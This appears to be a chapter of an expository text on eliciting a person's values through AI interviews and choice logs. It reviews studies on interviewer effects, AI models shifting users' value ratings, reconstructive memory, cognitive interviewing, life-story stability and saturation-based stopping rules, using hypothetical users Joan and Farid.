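An interviewer can change an answer when recording it. In the first round of Leybzon and colleagues' calls, a person asked to choose between "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" might say "liberal," and the AI interviewer would enter "somewhat liberal" without asking. The researchers then had it ask which one the person meant.

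Asking for confirmation creates a different problem, which appeared in an experiment with 1,800 Americans. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a text survey about national problems, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. One version asked no follow-up questions. In another, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the person to confirm the category. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail or a more relevant answer. The chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per question.

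The chatbot's follow-ups produced fuller and more informative answers, though people liked the survey slightly less. The chatbot also sorted answers moderately well, but it put somewhat too many into categories where they didn't belong because people tended to agree with its suggestions, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. It ran on a model based on GPT-3. A current model would surely suggest fewer wrong categories, but the person's agreement would be no better at catching the remaining errors.

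Users may agree too readily when a system reads their value profile back to them. If an AI asks Joan, "So you want your mother to keep running her own life, even at some risk of injury. Is that right?", she may say yes because it's close enough and she wants to move on. The AI would do better to ask what the statement gets wrong, or to offer two plausible readings of her story and have her choose.

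The way developers set up an AI interviewer also matters, even when the underlying model is the same. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers from earlier research, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three subjects: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI in office work, for a total of 450 interviews of up to half an hour. Park and colleagues' interviewer covered the planned topics best and drew out the most relevant material. It asked specific questions about every topic, asked for more when an answer lacked detail, and made clear when it was changing the subject.

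Another interviewer, called InterviewGPT, tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a full enough answer. "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," one participant complained, "and the answer is no." Repetition was the most common failing in the interviews that people rated worst. It could also distort people's answers, because a person who hears the same question several times may reasonably conclude that her first answer was wrong, and might change it.

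People who felt uncomfortable often didn't tell the AI interviewer. Some pressed a button to report a question or left a note in the survey afterwards, so the AI had no reason to change course until the button alerted it. Participants simulated with language models were more likely to say outright that they didn't want to discuss something, and the AI then moved on. An interviewer tested only on simulated people will therefore seem more considerate than it is. Joan might answer a painful question about her grandmother's death briefly and politely, and the death would then look unimportant to her in the transcript.

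### An experiment on value priorities

These studies show how people answer an AI interviewer, but not whether the conversation changes what they consider important. The best evidence on that comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment with 200 American adults. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their plan before they collected the data.

In each of three rounds, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote that person advice, and rated 19 short portraits from Schwartz's values questionnaire on a six-point scale. No portrait appeared twice, and the researchers varied the order of the dilemmas. One dilemma was about a 23-year-old who paid half the family's rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability, but had signed a lease on a home two hours away. The others were about a better-paid job in another city and a family quarrel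 over what an 18-year-old should study.

Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions mentioned no values. The other 50 participants, the comparison group, read a fixed text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers had compiled this text from the same three models' output. It appeared in the same chat window and under the "Thinking partner" label, but these participants couldn't reply. The experiment therefore measured the effect of talking with an AI beyond the effect of reading AI-written text.

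The main score was how much more weight someone gave to personal values than to social ones:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × concern for others) / 10

Here openness covers independence and new experiences, self-enhancement covers achievement and power, and conservation covers security and tradition. Each multiplier is the number of portraits for that group of values. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so that someone who rated everything highly wouldn't appear to have different priorities. To measure the effect, they took each chat group's change in score from the first round to the second and subtracted the comparison group's change.

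All four groups began on the social side of the scale. After the conversations, the ChatGPT group had moved 0.43 points towards personal values relative to the comparison group, the Claude group 0.38 and the Gemini group 0.31. These shifts are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, they would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. They are also roughly three times the typical difference between human interviewers when ρ is 0.02. Nearly all of the change came from self-enhancement, as people rated ambition and success higher than before while their ratings of caring for others stayed about the same.

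The shift didn't last. After the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the chat groups differed from the comparison group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and no difference was statistically significant. A different change appeared only in the third round, when profiles in the chat groups varied less around their group's average than at the start, while those in the comparison group varied more. This was mainly because people in the chat groups differed less in how sharply they ranked some values above others. The researchers found no sign that people in the chat groups had come to rank values in the same order.

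An effect that fades within minutes can still matter, because participants were under it while writing their advice, and people usually consult an AI when they are about to decide something. If an assistant interviewed Farid about his mother and had him fill in a questionnaire straight afterwards, it would also store his temporary answers as his values.

The experiment can't show what caused the shift. The conversations took several minutes longer than reading, so some of the shift may come from having more time to think about the dilemma. The dilemmas were also other people's. Farid might be harder to sway about his own mother, or easier, since he would probably talk for longer and reveal more. Participants who rated the AI highly didn't shift detectably more than the rest, so people's opinions of the AI couldn't be used to tell who had been influenced.

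Three companies' models pushed people in almost the same direction, which is the most worrying finding for a values interview. A developer who interviewed half of the users with Claude and half with Gemini would have found little difference between the two groups and might have concluded that both models were neutral. The researchers detected the shift only because they had a group that didn't talk to any model.

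### The same influences on choices between replies

Similar influences affect people's choices between replies. The wording of the instruction, such as to pick the "more helpful" reply, can affect the choice, and so can the order and length of the replies. Unlike with an interviewer's manner, a developer can often measure these effects and remove them.

Suppose Joan's reward for the reply about grab rails is 0.5 higher than for the reply about fitting out a room, and that being on the right adds 0.5 to either reply's reward. When the grab-rail reply is on the right, the difference is 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will pick it 73% of the time. When it is on the left, the two effects cancel out, and the formula predicts 50%. If the developer puts each reply on the right half the time, the model can estimate the effect of position separately and recover the true difference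 of 0.5.

Length is harder to correct for. In *PRISM-X*, longer first replies were much more likely to win, and a developer can estimate that effect in the same way. But a longer reply may contain more useful advice, so correcting fully for length could remove part of what Joan actually likes about the reply.

No correction can make up for replies the person was never shown. If one model writes all the candidate replies, or one AI conducts all the interviews, its bias is the same for every user, so more data won't expose it.

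An interviewer has fewer ways to cancel out the effects of order. A developer can show Joan the same two replies again with their positions reversed, but an interviewer who has already asked about her grandmother can't repeat the question as if it were new to her. To learn how the order of questions affects the answers, the developer has to vary it between users.

### Checking an interview

Telling the AI to be neutral is a sensible start. Wuttke and colleagues instructed theirs to take no position and to ask follow-up questions that let people elaborate without steering them. The interviews began with a reminder that there were no right or wrong answers. An AI that asks "What happened after that?" lets Joan decide what mattered, while one that says "That must have been humiliating for her" tells Joan what mattered. Questions about a particular memory seem especially useful. In *Chatbots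 for Data Collection in Surveys*, they produced the best answers overall, and participants found questions asking for explanations more repetitive.

But the instructions in the value-shift experiment were neutral too, so a developer also has to check what the interviewer does. In Ivey and colleagues' study, a language model identified leading questions about as reliably as experts did. Tests with simulated participants also predicted how many leading questions each AI interviewer would ask real people, with a correlation of 0.98, so a developer can find most of these before interviewing real users. The correlation for comfort was only 0.60, which is a good reason to give users a button to skip a question without explaining why.

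The choice of follow-up questions needs a separate check, because a transcript can be one-sided even if none of the questions are leading. If the interviewer asks Joan for a time when independence mattered, it should also ask for a time when something else mattered more. Near the end, it can repeat an important question from the opposite direction. If it asked early on what Joan's mother would need to stay at home, it could later ask what would convince Joan that her mother should leave. If the two answers imply different limits, the assistant should store both and treat the question as unresolved.

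A second interviewer should ideally be human, at least for a sample of users, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in the same direction. A cheaper alternative is to give Joan the values questionnaire before the interview and again some days later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommends measuring values beforehand, separately or after a delay, for a similar reason.

Finally, the developer should keep a log of what prompted each statement in the profile, along with the date, the model's version and the voice it used. For Joan, part of it might look like this:

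| What Joan said | What came just before | How she came to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Her grandmother asked permission to open a window | "Why did you pick that reply?" | Brought it up herself |
| The move was right by the last winter | "Was the move ever the right thing?" | Answered a follow-up question |
| Safety at night comes before everything else | "So safety at night comes before everything else?" | Agreed with the interviewer's wording |

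All three might appear equally firm in a value profile, but the last is mostly the interviewer's wording. Before relying on it, the assistant should ask Joan what matters most to her at night and let her answer in her own words.

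## How memory changes the account of a life

Even if an interviewer never steers her, Joan can describe her grandmother only as she remembers her now. Psychologists call memory reconstructive, meaning that people rebuild an event from fragments and fill the gaps with general knowledge, later experience and their present views. This can feel just like replaying a recording. Since the afternoon with the window, Joan has argued with her brother about care homes and watched her own mother grow frail, and either could have changed how she remembers that afternoon.

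Usually nobody can check such a memory. John Dean's memories of the White House are a famous exception.

### Dean's testimony and Nixon's tapes

In June 1973, John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings on covering up the White House's part in the Watergate burglary. His account was so detailed that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compared Dean's account of two conversations with the transcripts.

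Dean testified that Nixon began the first meeting, in September 1972, by praising his work on the case, and that he warned Nixon the case might one day unravel. Nixon didn't compliment Dean until later in the meeting, in a striking phrase about putting his fingers in the leaks, which Dean had forgotten. Instead of warning Nixon, Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down." Neisser thinks Dean remembered the meeting as he wished it had gone.

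Dean remembered the first hour of the second meeting, in March 1973, much better, when he delivered a report that he had prepared in advance and probably went over again afterwards. He forgot almost all of the rest of the meeting. Nixon said repeatedly that day that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars, and Dean remembered this but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier. He said he could "very vividly" recall Nixon rolling back his chair to say it, but the transcript of the earlier meeting contains no such remark.

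Yet Dean was right about what mattered most to the committee. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay for silence. Neisser calls such memories "repisodic" because what feels like one episode represents many similar ones. Joan's memory of the window may likewise stand for months of small requests. If so, it would be a fair summary of life in her uncle's house, but poor evidence of what anyone said on a particular afternoon.

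Pressing someone for detail can make their account less accurate. Dean first admitted that he had inferred Nixon's pleasure at the indictments. But Senator Howard Baker kept asking what Nixon had said, and Dean finally agreed that his version of a compliment from Nixon was close to the exact language. If an AI interviewer keeps asking Joan for her uncle's words, she may supply some even if she doesn't remember what he said.

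Neisser could compare only two conversations, and he suspected that Dean's ambition and the importance of the occasion made Dean reconstruct more than most people would. But larger studies of ordinary people have found similar problems.

### Ten years of memories of 11 September

Within about ten days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers began asking people across the United States how they had heard the news. They repeated the questions after 11 months, three years and ten years. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) reports on the 202 people who answered all four surveys. Six questions covered matters such as where people were, what they were doing and how they felt.

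After 11 months, 63% of the answers matched the original ones. After ten years about 60% did, so nearly all the change had happened in the first year. People's average confidence stayed above 4 on a five-point scale throughout, and after ten years the more confident people were no more consistent than the rest. One participant first reported making breakfast in a kitchen. A year later they remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in both later surveys they remembered ironing there.

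People tended to repeat such errors rather than correct them. They did correct many of their mistakes about the attacks themselves, because films and news reports reminded them of the facts. For example, the share who knew where President Bush had been rose from about 60% to 85% after Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* came out. No film or news report will correct Joan's story about her grandmother, so if she has it wrong, she will probably keep telling it that way unless a relative objects.

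The study measured consistency, and a first report could itself have been wrong. But it was probably the more accurate one in most cases, because participants gave it so soon after the event. *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11* (Cuc, Hirst and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the first three years, found that people remembered their emotional reactions less well than where they had been or who had told them. This is a problem for a values interviewer, who will usually care more about how Joan felt at her uncle's house than about which room she was in.

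### Past opinions that resemble present ones

People also misremember their past opinions. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, describe a study by political scientist Gregory Markus, who used interviews with parents and their children from 1973 and 1982. Both times, participants gave their views on subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women, and in 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 answers. Their views had been fairly stable, but they remembered their earlier views as closer to their current ones than they were.

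Another study they describe, by Richard Niemi and colleagues, is more striking. Between 1972 and 1976, about 22% of a panel of Americans changed which party they identified with. Of those who had changed, 91% said they hadn't. Of those who hadn't changed, 96% said so correctly. In a group of 1,000 people, that works out as

unchanged, and said so: 780 × 0.96 ≈ 749

changed, but said they hadn't: 220 × 0.91 ≈ 200

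Of the 949 people who reported no change in their party, 200, or 21%, had in fact changed. Since 22% of the whole panel had changed, a researcher would have learned almost nothing from hearing someone say that her party was the same.

The psychologist Michael Ross suggested that people make such errors because they work out a past opinion by starting from their present one and adjusting it according to a theory of how opinions change. Most people assume that their views stay much the same, at least over a few years, so they adjust too little. Their theory can also make them adjust too much. Markus found that parents thought their views had changed more than their children's had, although the amount of change did not differ significantly. Lowenthal and Loewenstein suggest that the parents believed people grow more conservative with age.

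*From Primary to Presidency*, a more recent study, followed 602 Americans through the 2016 election and also found that their present attitudes strongly influenced how they remembered their past ones. This influence can be useful because, as the UCI School of Social Ecology points out, updating memories lets people correct old misunderstandings and keep what they have learned.

If Joan says she has always thought old people should stay in their own homes, an assistant can take this as a good report of what she thinks now, but not as evidence that she has thought so for years and will therefore think so for many more. Lowenthal and Loewenstein's own survey suggests that Joan couldn't predict well whether her view will last, either. In August 1996, they asked Pennsylvania voters how likely they were to change their views on two issues and two presidential candidates by October, and the voters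 tended to underestimate how much their views would change.

### The death of Luigi Trastulli

Oral historians have long known that the people they interview get things wrong, and some historians treat the errors as evidence. The best-known example comes from Alessandro Portelli's *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991). In March 1949, police killed Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker, in the Italian town of Terni as workers left the factory to protest against Italy's joining NATO. When Portelli interviewed people there decades later, many said Trastulli had died in 1953, during street fighting over mass layoffs at the steelworks.

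Portelli tried to explain why people had moved Trastulli's death from the protest against NATO to the layoffs of 1953. The layoffs had been a turning point for the town, while the protest had come to seem minor. It was painful to accept that a young man had died over so little and that his fellow workers had done nothing in response. The later date gave his death a cause that seemed important enough, and placed it in a fight in which the workers had hit back. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what his death meant to the people who remembered it, though poor evidence of when and why he died.

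Suppose Joan's uncle says that her grandmother asked about the window because opening it would have set off the burglar alarm. Joan's story would then be misleading about her uncle, but it would still show that Joan dreads a life in which an old woman has to ask permission for small things, and an assistant could go on using it as evidence of that.

The same tolerance should not extend to facts that the advice depends on. If Joan remembers her mother managing alone after an operation in 2019, when in fact a carer came every morning for six weeks, an assistant that believes her may recommend too little help. Joan's error might well show how much she wants her mother to be independent, but her mother would still need help getting out of the bath.

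Portelli's method also relies on evidence that a personal assistant usually lacks. He could recognize the error because contemporary records gave the true date, and he could reasonably look for a shared meaning in it because many people had made the same mistake. If Joan alone puts her grandmother's move in the wrong year, she may simply have mixed up two summers, and an assistant that found deep significance in every such error would be tiresome and usually wrong.

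### Telling the same life again

People usually choose different events when they tell their life story again. In *Continuity and Change in the Life Story* (2006), McAdams and colleagues asked college students to describe ten important scenes from their lives, then asked again three months and three years later. Only 28% of the original scenes reappeared after three months, and 22% after three years.

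A student with several good candidates for a high point might choose a different one each time without having forgotten the others or changed their mind about them. Students whose first accounts were more positive or more complex than other students' still tended to give accounts like that later, and the motives they described showed some continuity. Over the three years, their stories also became more complex and contained more about personal growth.

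For *How Stable Is the Personal Past?* (2017), Christin Köber and Tilmann Habermas followed 164 people in six age groups for up to eight years. They measured how many of their most important memories and how many parts of a short life narrative people repeated in later tellings. Stability rose between the ages of 8 and 24, a range that includes most college students, and levelled off in middle adulthood. People were more likely to repeat memories of events that most people go through at about the same age, and the narratives were more stable than the individual memories.

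So a developer shouldn't read much into Joan's leaving her grandmother out of a second interview. If she instead describes how a hospital ward wouldn't let her father keep his own clothes, she is expressing much the same concern, and two different stories are better evidence of that concern than one story told twice. It would be more worrying if she told the story of the window again but now thought her uncle had been right, because the story would then mean something different to her.

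The persistent tone or motive in these studies is much more general than the rules an assistant needs. The studies didn't test whether someone who makes an exception for an old person wandering at night would make the same exception three years later.

### The investigative cognitive interview

Some interviewing methods can improve recall. In the 1980s, the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the investigative cognitive interview to help police question witnesses. Its original form had four main techniques.

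Suppose an interviewer wants to know about the evening when Farid, who was working abroad, heard that his father was ill and decided to wait until the weekend to fly home. She first has him restore the context by recalling the room, what he could hear, who was there and how he felt. Dean had done something similar when he used a file of newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing at each point in the scandal. Next, Farid reports everything he remembers, even details that seem trivial or incomplete, such as his sister phoning from the hospital car park.

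He then goes through the events in a different order, perhaps starting when he closed his laptop and working backwards. This makes it harder for him to fill gaps in his memory with what usually happens on such an evening. Finally, he considers the events from another perspective, such as his sister's. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes an experiment by Richard Anderson and James Pichert in which people read a story about two boys in a house, imagining themselves as either a burglar or a home buyer. When they switched roles after recalling the story once, they remembered further details that suited the new role. With a real event, the interviewer has to make clear that Farid should report only what he remembers, or Farid may start guessing what his sister thought.

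In a 1999 meta-analysis, Günter Köhnken and colleagues combined 55 comparisons between cognitive and ordinary interviews, involving nearly 2,500 people. The cognitive interview increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of errors by 0.28. Overall, 85% of the details people gave were correct, compared with 82% in ordinary interviews. The share of correct details and the number of errors can both rise when people give more details. For example, a witness might give 50 details in an ordinary interview, 41 of them correct, and 80 in a cognitive interview, 68 of them correct. The share of correct details is slightly higher, but there are 12 errors instead of nine. A 2010 meta-analysis by Amina Memon and colleagues also found a large increase in correct details and a small one in errors.

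The method suits past decisions because they happened at a particular time and place. Farid can return in his mind to the room and the phone call, and someone may be able to check the date of his ticket. A value like "Family comes first" has no scene to picture or events to recall in reverse order. If an interviewer asks Farid to report everything about it, he will probably produce more arguments for it, which he could invent as easily as recall.

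The evidence is indirect even for decisions. In most of the experiments, people watched a film or a staged event and described it fairly soon afterwards, and researchers counted details such as the colour of a coat. Remembering the phone call better may help Farid explain why he waited, but the experiments don't show that it makes his explanation more accurate.

### Records made at the time

Another solution is to rely less on memory. Schwarz (2007) argues that autobiographical memory is limited, so better techniques, such as the event history calendar, which helps people place events in time, can improve retrospective reports only so far. He suggests asking people about the present instead.

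A log of Joan's choices does this automatically. If she picked the reply about grab rails on 3 March, the assistant needn't ask her in September which reply she preferred. If she has since changed her mind without noticing, the log will be more accurate than her memory. But each entry covers only one moment and the replies she happened to see. On 3 March she may have just come from the hospital, frightened and short of sleep, and the log won't show that unless someone asked her at the time. Nixon's tapes would also have been hard to interpret without witnesses to explain what the people in the room were trying to do.

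A short interview right after an important choice would combine some advantages of both methods. Joan could answer two questions, such as "What made you pick this one?" and "What is going on at the moment?", in a minute. Most of the forgetting in the study of 11 September happened within the first year, so an early account is worth having for events as well as choices, even if a longer interview follows.

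Records made at the time can also disagree with a person's later judgment even when the person has forgotten nothing important. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly, though it still hurt. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total.

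Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule. People judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy and judged the whole procedure afterwards. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak and end predict later evaluations well, but that the average of all the moments predicts them about as well. The rule is therefore a useful approximation, but researchers have tested it mostly on experiences much shorter than caring for a parent.

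Suppose Farid's mother stays with him for a trial fortnight. Each evening he rates the day, and 12 of the 14 ratings are good. On the last night she falls in the hall, and a week later he calls the fortnight a disaster. To predict whether he will invite her again, an assistant should probably use his later judgment, since the people in the cold-water experiment chose by what they remembered. It should look at the daily ratings if it is helping him arrange better days.

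Farid's later judgment may reflect something that his nightly ratings leave out. The fall may have shown him that his house is dangerous, which matters more than 12 pleasant evenings. He might also rate most evenings as exhausting and still be glad, a year later, that he had his mother with him, because looking after her matters to him in a way that a nightly comfort score doesn't measure. The assistant can show him both the ratings and his later judgment, and ask which should count for the decision he is making.

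### Dating and revising a person's account

An assistant should store both when a remembered event happened and when the person described it. The event date will often be a guess, and the record should mark it as one. "Around 2009, according to Joan in March 2026" is more useful than "2009," especially if a photograph or an old message later turns up with a different date.

The assistant should also store the event separately from the person's interpretation of it. In Joan's story, the event is that her grandmother asked permission to open a window, and Joan's interpretation is that her uncle had taken over her grandmother's life. If the assistant stores only "Joan's uncle was controlling," it can't tell which part to change when Joan hears about the burglar alarm.

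Suppose Joan does hear about it in September, and now thinks her uncle was nervous about break-ins and should have explained the alarm better. The assistant should use this version when it advises her, but keep the March one with its date. The earlier version helps explain her choices in the spring and gives her a chance to notice that her view has changed, which she might otherwise deny as sincerely as the Americans who had switched parties did. The newer account isn't necessarily better, because she may have been repeating it to keep the peace with her uncle, and retelling an event with a slant can bias how a person remembers it later.

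When Joan's two accounts would lead to different advice, the assistant can show her both and ask which she would stand by today. It shouldn't average them and conclude that she half believes her uncle was controlling, because she didn't say that in either account.

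## How much interviewing is enough for one person

An interviewer could talk to Joan for years and keep hearing new stories, so a developer needs some reason to stop. Qualitative researchers usually cite saturation, the point at which further interviewing adds little new information.

### Saturation in studies of groups

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea of saturation in 1967 as part of grounded theory, a method of building theories from interviews and observations. The researcher analyses each interview before arranging the next, and looks for people who might extend or contradict the theory so far. A category in the theory, such as "fear of being a burden," reaches saturation when interviewing new people no longer adds anything to it.

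Other researchers later borrowed the term without the method and used it to decide how many people to interview. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) report in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* that many health journals had come to require saturation, yet 24 textbooks offered almost no guidance on recognizing it. They therefore measured it in 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about how women discuss sex and how truthfully they answer researchers' questions. Analysts read the transcripts six at a time and counted the new codes, or labels for themes, that each batch required. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them in the first six interviews and 100 by the twelfth. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more, one of which was about something new.

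The researchers concluded that 12 interviews would often be enough, but only for fairly similar people answering the same questions on a narrow subject. They warned that saturation would be "a moving target" in unstructured interviews, since new questions bring new answers.

Understanding a theme also takes more interviewing than hearing about it. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) analysed 25 interviews about why patients at an HIV clinic in Atlanta kept coming or stopped. The first interview produced 53% of the codes, and the first nine produced 91%. The researchers then traced nine important codes through all the transcripts to find when people stopped adding new aspects to them. For "time," which included travel and waiting, this happened by the ninth interview. It took 17 interviews for "disclosure" and 24 for "HIV stigma." People were still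 adding to "responsibility for health" in the last interview.

Researchers often declare saturation without any such test. Hennink and colleagues describe a review of 18 articles from one journal, all of which mentioned saturation. In 15 of them, the researchers claimed to have reached it without making clear how. A review of 220 focus-group studies found that some researchers claimed saturation even though they had kept to a sample size they chose in advance.

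Francis and colleagues, who did the first of those reviews, proposed a test in which researchers analyse an initial set of interviews, such as ten, and stop once three in a row add nothing new. One of their studies met this standard after 17 interviews, and another hadn't met it after 14. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged care homes, uses a percentage instead. The analyst counts the codes in a first set of interviews, divides the number of new codes in the next few by that total, and stops when the result is 5% or less.

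Even a careful count of the interviews needed to reach saturation depends on how finely the analyst divides the material. Guest and colleagues mention some researchers who use more than 500 codes and others who might take four or five themes from a large set of interviews. The second group will reach saturation much sooner with the same transcripts.

### From many people to one

All these figures are for the number of people needed to cover what a group thinks, whereas Joan's developer wants to know how many hours of interviewing it takes to cover what Joan thinks. In a group study, one person may mention what another forgot, but if Joan forgets to mention her grandmother's last winter, nobody else can supply it. A theme that only one person in 60 raises may matter little to a report on the group, while an exception Joan mentions once could decide what her assistant should advise.

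Joan's sessions aren't independent, either. In the second hour she remembers what she said in the first, and may repeat it to be consistent. If the interviewer keeps asking about the window, the repeated questions may keep new themes from appearing. But stories may never run out, because people who retell their lives mostly choose different scenes each time, so it makes more sense to count new concerns and new limits on those concerns than new stories.

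Joan also changes over time. Guest and colleagues collected their interviews within three months, but an assistant may serve Joan for years. If a concern first comes up in her tenth session, the interviewer may have missed it earlier, or it may have begun when her mother fell.

The difference between hearing and understanding does apply when interviewing one person. Joan will probably mention independence in the first five minutes. Learning what she would give up for it, and when she would stop insisting on it, could take many more questions. An interviewer who stops as soon as topics begin to repeat may have a list of her values without knowing their limits.

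### Shortened interviews

The best evidence on how much of one person's interview a model needs comes from Park and colleagues. In an exploratory analysis, they randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour transcript, the equivalent of 96 minutes, and had the model predict the participant's survey answers from the rest. Accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 69.4% for the full interview and 60.4% for demographic facts alone. The remaining fifth therefore kept about three-quarters of the gain:

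(67.1 − 60.4) / (69.4 − 60.4) = 6.7 / 9.0 = 74%

They also had a language model turn each full transcript into a bulleted summary, which removed the person's own way of speaking. Accuracy with the summaries was 68.7%, which preserved 92% of the gain. For predictions of personality, the correlation was 0.80 with the shortened transcripts, 0.82 with the summaries and 0.83 with the full transcripts. The researchers suspect that once a model has the relevant information, further detail rarely changes its prediction.

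This doesn't mean a 24-minute interview would do nearly as well. Random deletion can leave fragments from every part of a two-hour conversation, whereas an interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes might not have got past the life story. A short interview that touched on every subject might work, but the researchers would have to test one.

The result also applies only to survey answers and personality. In the games for money, even the full interview didn't improve on demographic facts, so a shorter one had no gain to preserve. A developer who checks only whether accuracy is still rising can't tell whether the model has learned most of what it can from the interview or has learned nothing useful. A summary that is good enough for survey questions may also leave out Joan's exception, because few survey questions depend on anything so specific.

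### How many choices

Learning from choices can level off remarkably early. Zhang and colleagues varied how many of each user's past choices their reward model, P-GenRM, received on the Chatbot Arena data:

| Past choices per user | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Three choices would take Joan about a minute. The researchers argue that three is the smallest number that can reveal a consistent pattern. But the standard errors are around two points, and the data came from only 131 users. The researchers didn't test more than four choices, so accuracy might rise again after 20 or 50. P-GenRM had also learned from other users how to interpret a few choices. With only one or two choices, it was less accurate than a model that treats everyone alike (67.2%), so using very little personal data can reduce accuracy.

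Three different choices also give little information about how strongly Joan feels. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, October 2026) shows why this matters when a developer ranks AI models by how much users value them on average. Suppose 70% of users prefer model A by a reward difference of 1, and 30% prefer model B by a difference of 3. A's average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time, so A gets about 53% of the votes. A would still come first if a million people voted once each.

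Repeated votes by the same person on the same task reveal the strong minority. A developer needs more repeats when the models are closer on average. If the average gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the simplest method needs roughly 100 times as many repeats, while the best methods need about twice as many. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

They were ranking models for a population, so their result doesn't give the number of comparisons Joan would need. Their mathematics also assumes each repeated choice is independent, but Joan would remember what she picked a minute ago.

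### More context and better questions

More conversation can improve one kind of prediction about a person but not another. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot interview people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning, and kept data from 54 of them. Models then used parts of each interview to infer what the person currently believed, such as whether more reliable cameras would increase support for surveillance, and to predict how the person's opinion would change under new conditions, such as if the authorities kept footage for only two days.

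With the full interview, accuracy on current beliefs was 5.2 points higher than at the starting point, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Accuracy on changes of opinion stayed within one point however much of the interview the models received. There was room for improvement on both tasks, because participants who repeated them two weeks later matched their earlier answers about 85% of the time. However, only 13 people provided usable retests.

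The subject of the interview made a much larger difference. When GPT-4o had to predict someone's views on one topic from an interview about another, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 58.6% for current beliefs and from 63.1% to 44.6% for changes of opinion. So another hour about Joan's career is unlikely to help her assistant advise her about her mother. More time on her present views may also not show how they would change if her mother began wandering at night.

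A developer can also get more from a short interview by choosing each question carefully. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) did this with American and British answers to the World Values Survey. Before each question, their system estimates how much each remaining question would help it predict the answers it needs, then asks the most informative one. It stops when the best remaining question's estimated benefit falls below a set fraction of the first question's. On average, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement gained from the full set of answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%.

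The system could skip so many questions because it had learned from thousands of other people which answers tend to go together. No such data exist for Joan's rule about wandering at night. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) offers a way to start without survey data. A language model predicts how invented personas would answer, and the method uses each of the user's replies to work out which personas the user resembles. This might work badly for a user who resembles none of them.

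Later questions should also depend on earlier answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) measures this by how often two users who answer the same question differently get different next questions, so a fixed questionnaire would score zero. If Joan says her mother should stay at home and Farid says his should move in, the interviewer should probably ask Joan what would change her mind and Farid what his mother wants.

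These systems stop when they predict that more questions would reveal little, and that prediction can be wrong. If a system has misclassified Farid as a typical supporter of independent living, it may stop asking him questions too soon. A developer needs to check the system's predictions against decisions the person has made.

### A stopping rule for one person

Suppose Joan's developer writes a set of decisions like those she will bring to her assistant. Some concern her mother as she is now, and others change one circumstance, such as her mother's memory or the cost of care. Joan answers them all before the first interview, so the interviews can't influence her answers, and answers some again two weeks later. The interviewer never sees them.

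After each session, a model predicts Joan's answers from everything she has said so far. The developer also counts the new concerns and limits from that session. If the first two sessions produced 20, one more in the third would be 5%. The interviews end when two sessions in a row bring no real improvement in accuracy and no more than 5% new material. Requiring both conditions guards against stopping while Joan is still revealing exceptions that the decisions don't cover.

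The difficulty is telling a real improvement from luck. Suppose every session changes the model's predictions for 15% of the decisions. A useful session corrects 10% and spoils 5%, so accuracy really rises by five points. A useless session corrects as many as it spoils. If the developer counts any rise of at least three points as an improvement, these are the approximate chances of seeing one:

| Decisions held back | After a useful session | After a useless session |
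|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 38% |
| 100 | 74% | 26% |
| 200 | 80% | 16% |
| 400 | 87% | 7% |

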